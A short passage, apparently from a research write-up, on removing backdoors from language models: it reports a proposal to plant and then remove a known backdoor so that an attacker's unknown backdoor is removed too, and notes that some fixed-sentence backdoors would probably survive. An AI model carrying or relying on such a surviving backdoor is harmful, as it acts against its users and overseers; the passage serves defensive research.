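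Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately plant a backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's unknown backdoor too. They found that removal tends to carry over when the two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's backdoor can't check in advance whether the changes are similar, and the fixed-sentence results show that some backdoors would probably survive.
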